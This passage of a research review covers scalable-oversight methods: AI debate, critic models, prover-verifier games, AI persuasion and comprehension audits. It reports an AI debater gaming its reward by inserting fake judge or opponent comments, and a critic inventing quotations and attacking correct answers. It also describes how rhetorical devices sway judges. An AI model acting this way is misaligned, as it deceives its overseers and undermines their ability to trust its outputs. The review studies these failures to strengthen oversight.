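| Debate, then a vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58% → 68% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58% → 68% |

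Debate corrected more people than it misled. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, and of the 38 who started with the right answer, 4 abandoned it. Consultancy corrected 16 of 39 people and misled 18 of 41, yet it raised their confidence more than debate did.

The voting groups never met, as the researchers formed them afterwards from people who had judged the same debate in three of the experiments. The 65.3% is therefore a new calculation from existing answers. When people did discuss a debate with each other, their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

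The final scores are weaker evidence than the changes of mind. People who guessed would average 50%, and a group of 92 guessers would end up at least as far from 50% as the debate group did about one time in six. Debate's final lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. The debate group improved more than the consultancy group, but it started ten points lower and so had more room to improve.

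The topics also limit what we can conclude, because each question depended on a fact that people could have looked up if the rules had allowed it. No outside experts verified the statements, and the participants were English speakers recruited online. The experiment provides good evidence that debate can help people with gaps in their knowledge, but little evidence about whether it helps them judge long proofs or 20-year plans, where they might not understand the arguments at all.

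Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that change could be due to chance. The stronger judges probably had many of the facts already, so debate gave them less new information.

Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. In discussions among three copies of one model, a judge that was the only one with the right answer changed it 26% of the time, while a judge that was the only one with a wrong answer changed it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the lone correct judge changed its answer 19% of the time, and the lone incorrect judge did so 26% of the time.

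### Supplying facts and checking reasoning

Earlier experiments, reviewed by Carro and colleagues, also suggest that debate helps most when the judge lacks information. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a text that the judge could not see, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that when no information was hidden, judges who read a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone. So debate may succeed partly by giving the judge facts, which is easier than helping her check reasoning she can't do herself.

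Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate could produce better training labels in the harder case, where the judge sees the whole problem. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, another copy of it agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

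| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4, possibly chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2, possibly chance |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the criticism without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions make sense. A critic that is no more accurate than the judge has little to offer, and if the judge accepts the criticism without checking it, someone still has to check the critic.

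Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. This matters in training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for its mistake. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

The help may also become less effective as models improve. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Elasky and colleagues summarize, measured oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. At a given difference in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. One response is to use a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. But if each of four supervision steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed together only 66% of the time.

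### Training a model through debate

Those experiments used debate to judge finished answers. In training, the debaters also learn what persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this with mathematics problems whose answers they knew but did not use for the reward. Gemini 2.5 Flash played both "Alice", who solved each problem, and "Bob", who criticized her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then gave eight verdicts. If six favored Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

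| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers.

More usefully, debate kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, as it did with learned rewards. Alice had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her answers. A developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than its two-point gain suggests.

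Debate worked only after the researchers limited Bob's critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, Bob won almost every time because long critiques impressed the judge. When the researchers also made the judge weaker, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

The debaters' instructions mattered less than their reward. In some runs, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because attacking earned him more reward. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. This is a serious limitation because the method depends on honest criticism being a good way to win. The experiment also covered only mathematics, where each answer was clearly right or wrong.

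*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest between advisers with a joint search for the *crux*, the point on which their disagreement depends. Either adviser may change its position. In the supersonic example, the crux might be whether any supersonic airliner was in service. On expert-level questions, weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with ordinary debate.

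However, the method assumes the advisers are broadly honest. When they agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, including any mistake they share, so her accuracy depends mostly on theirs.

### Critics and readable answers

A written critique takes fewer resources to produce than a debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for code. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticize.

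Critics also report problems that don't exist. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 15 of those and to 20 of the correct ones. An overseer who trusts every objection will reject 35 answers, more than half of them correct. If she can check each objection, she can keep the 20 correct answers and still reject the 15 wrong ones. Either way, she will accept the five wrong answers that the critic missed.

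*Beyond Imitation* (2026) later applied the same approach to scientific review, testing AI reviewers on papers with planted errors. Its own system found the most errors, and researchers who tried it considered it useful. But it often failed when someone tried to manipulate it, as an author who wants a paper accepted might.

Another approach is to train the model itself to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with a *prover-verifier game*. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell which are correct. Sometimes the prover has to write a convincing wrong solution, which teaches the verifier to avoid being fooled. Zhang and colleagues report that people with limited time also found the resulting solutions easier to check.

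The model trained to be checkable was less accurate, getting 60% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses two models to try to avoid this loss. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it, while keeping the same answer. The solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, whereas Kim and Lee's version of the original method scored 22.3%.

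Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations more easily. The translator only has to preserve the answer, so its explanation may have little to do with how the solver found that answer. That is acceptable if a person can check every step, but it makes the explanation poor evidence of the solver's own reasoning. Training also required correct answers, which people would not have for problems beyond their ability.

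### When does persuasion help the truth?

All these methods rely on a judge who responds to good arguments more than to persuasive technique, and language models are now very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations with people about British policy issues. The debaters moved people's views by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

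The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems can supply. In a follow-up, an AI system made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods, and whether they thought a speaker had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the speaker's claims that were false.

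These conversations had only one persuader and no correct answer, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested persuasion with an opponent present. They had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The device moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

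The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers kept only debates in which the device had already swayed at least one AI judge, which probably made the effect larger. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the device. A live opponent might do better. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

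People were also right 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this difference, because the order was fixed for each story and the two stories in which the truth came first may have been easier.

More persuasive debaters can still make a judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues found this in their experiments with a hidden text. A simple formula shows how both results can hold:

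P(judge chooses the truth) = 1 / (1 + e^−(E + Sₜ − S_f))

Here E is how much the evidence favors the truth, and Sₜ and S_f are the rhetorical skill of the true and false sides. If E is 0.4 and the two sides have equal rhetorical skill, the judge is right 60% of the time. Giving the false side 0.8 more skill reduces this to 40%. But if their rhetorical skill stays equal and both sides get better at finding evidence, raising E to 0.8, the judge is right 69% of the time.

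Persuasive skill helps when debaters use it to find evidence that the judge can check. For example, a debater who quotes the exact sentence in a contract gives the judge something to look up, while one who makes 37 claims in ten minutes may leave her no time to check any. Word limits reduce the advantage of making so many claims, but Kenton and colleagues point out that the limits can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

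### Testing whether people understand what they approve

A person can approve AI-made work because she understands it or because an AI system convinced her it was sound. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way for AI companies to tell the difference. An independent auditor selects a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible at short notice. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but they must answer the questions themselves.

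For each important part of the work, at least one person must be able to explain the design, how it works and why the team made its choices. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. If the team can't meet this requirement, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the group responsible loses its authority to release anything.

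The auditors need to examine only a random sample. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits, so the auditors would also have to look for warning signs.

Bodkin and colleagues found one such sign in public AI software projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for code with signs of AI use and by 54% for other code. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, or the code may have needed less correction.

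Nobody has tried these audits yet. They would test whether people can follow the reasons for a piece of work, but a team could explain its method perfectly and still share a mistake with the AI that designed it. The auditors would also need to understand the work well enough to recognise a bad explanation. If an AI system invented a training method that no person could explain, the team would fail its audit even if the method worked.
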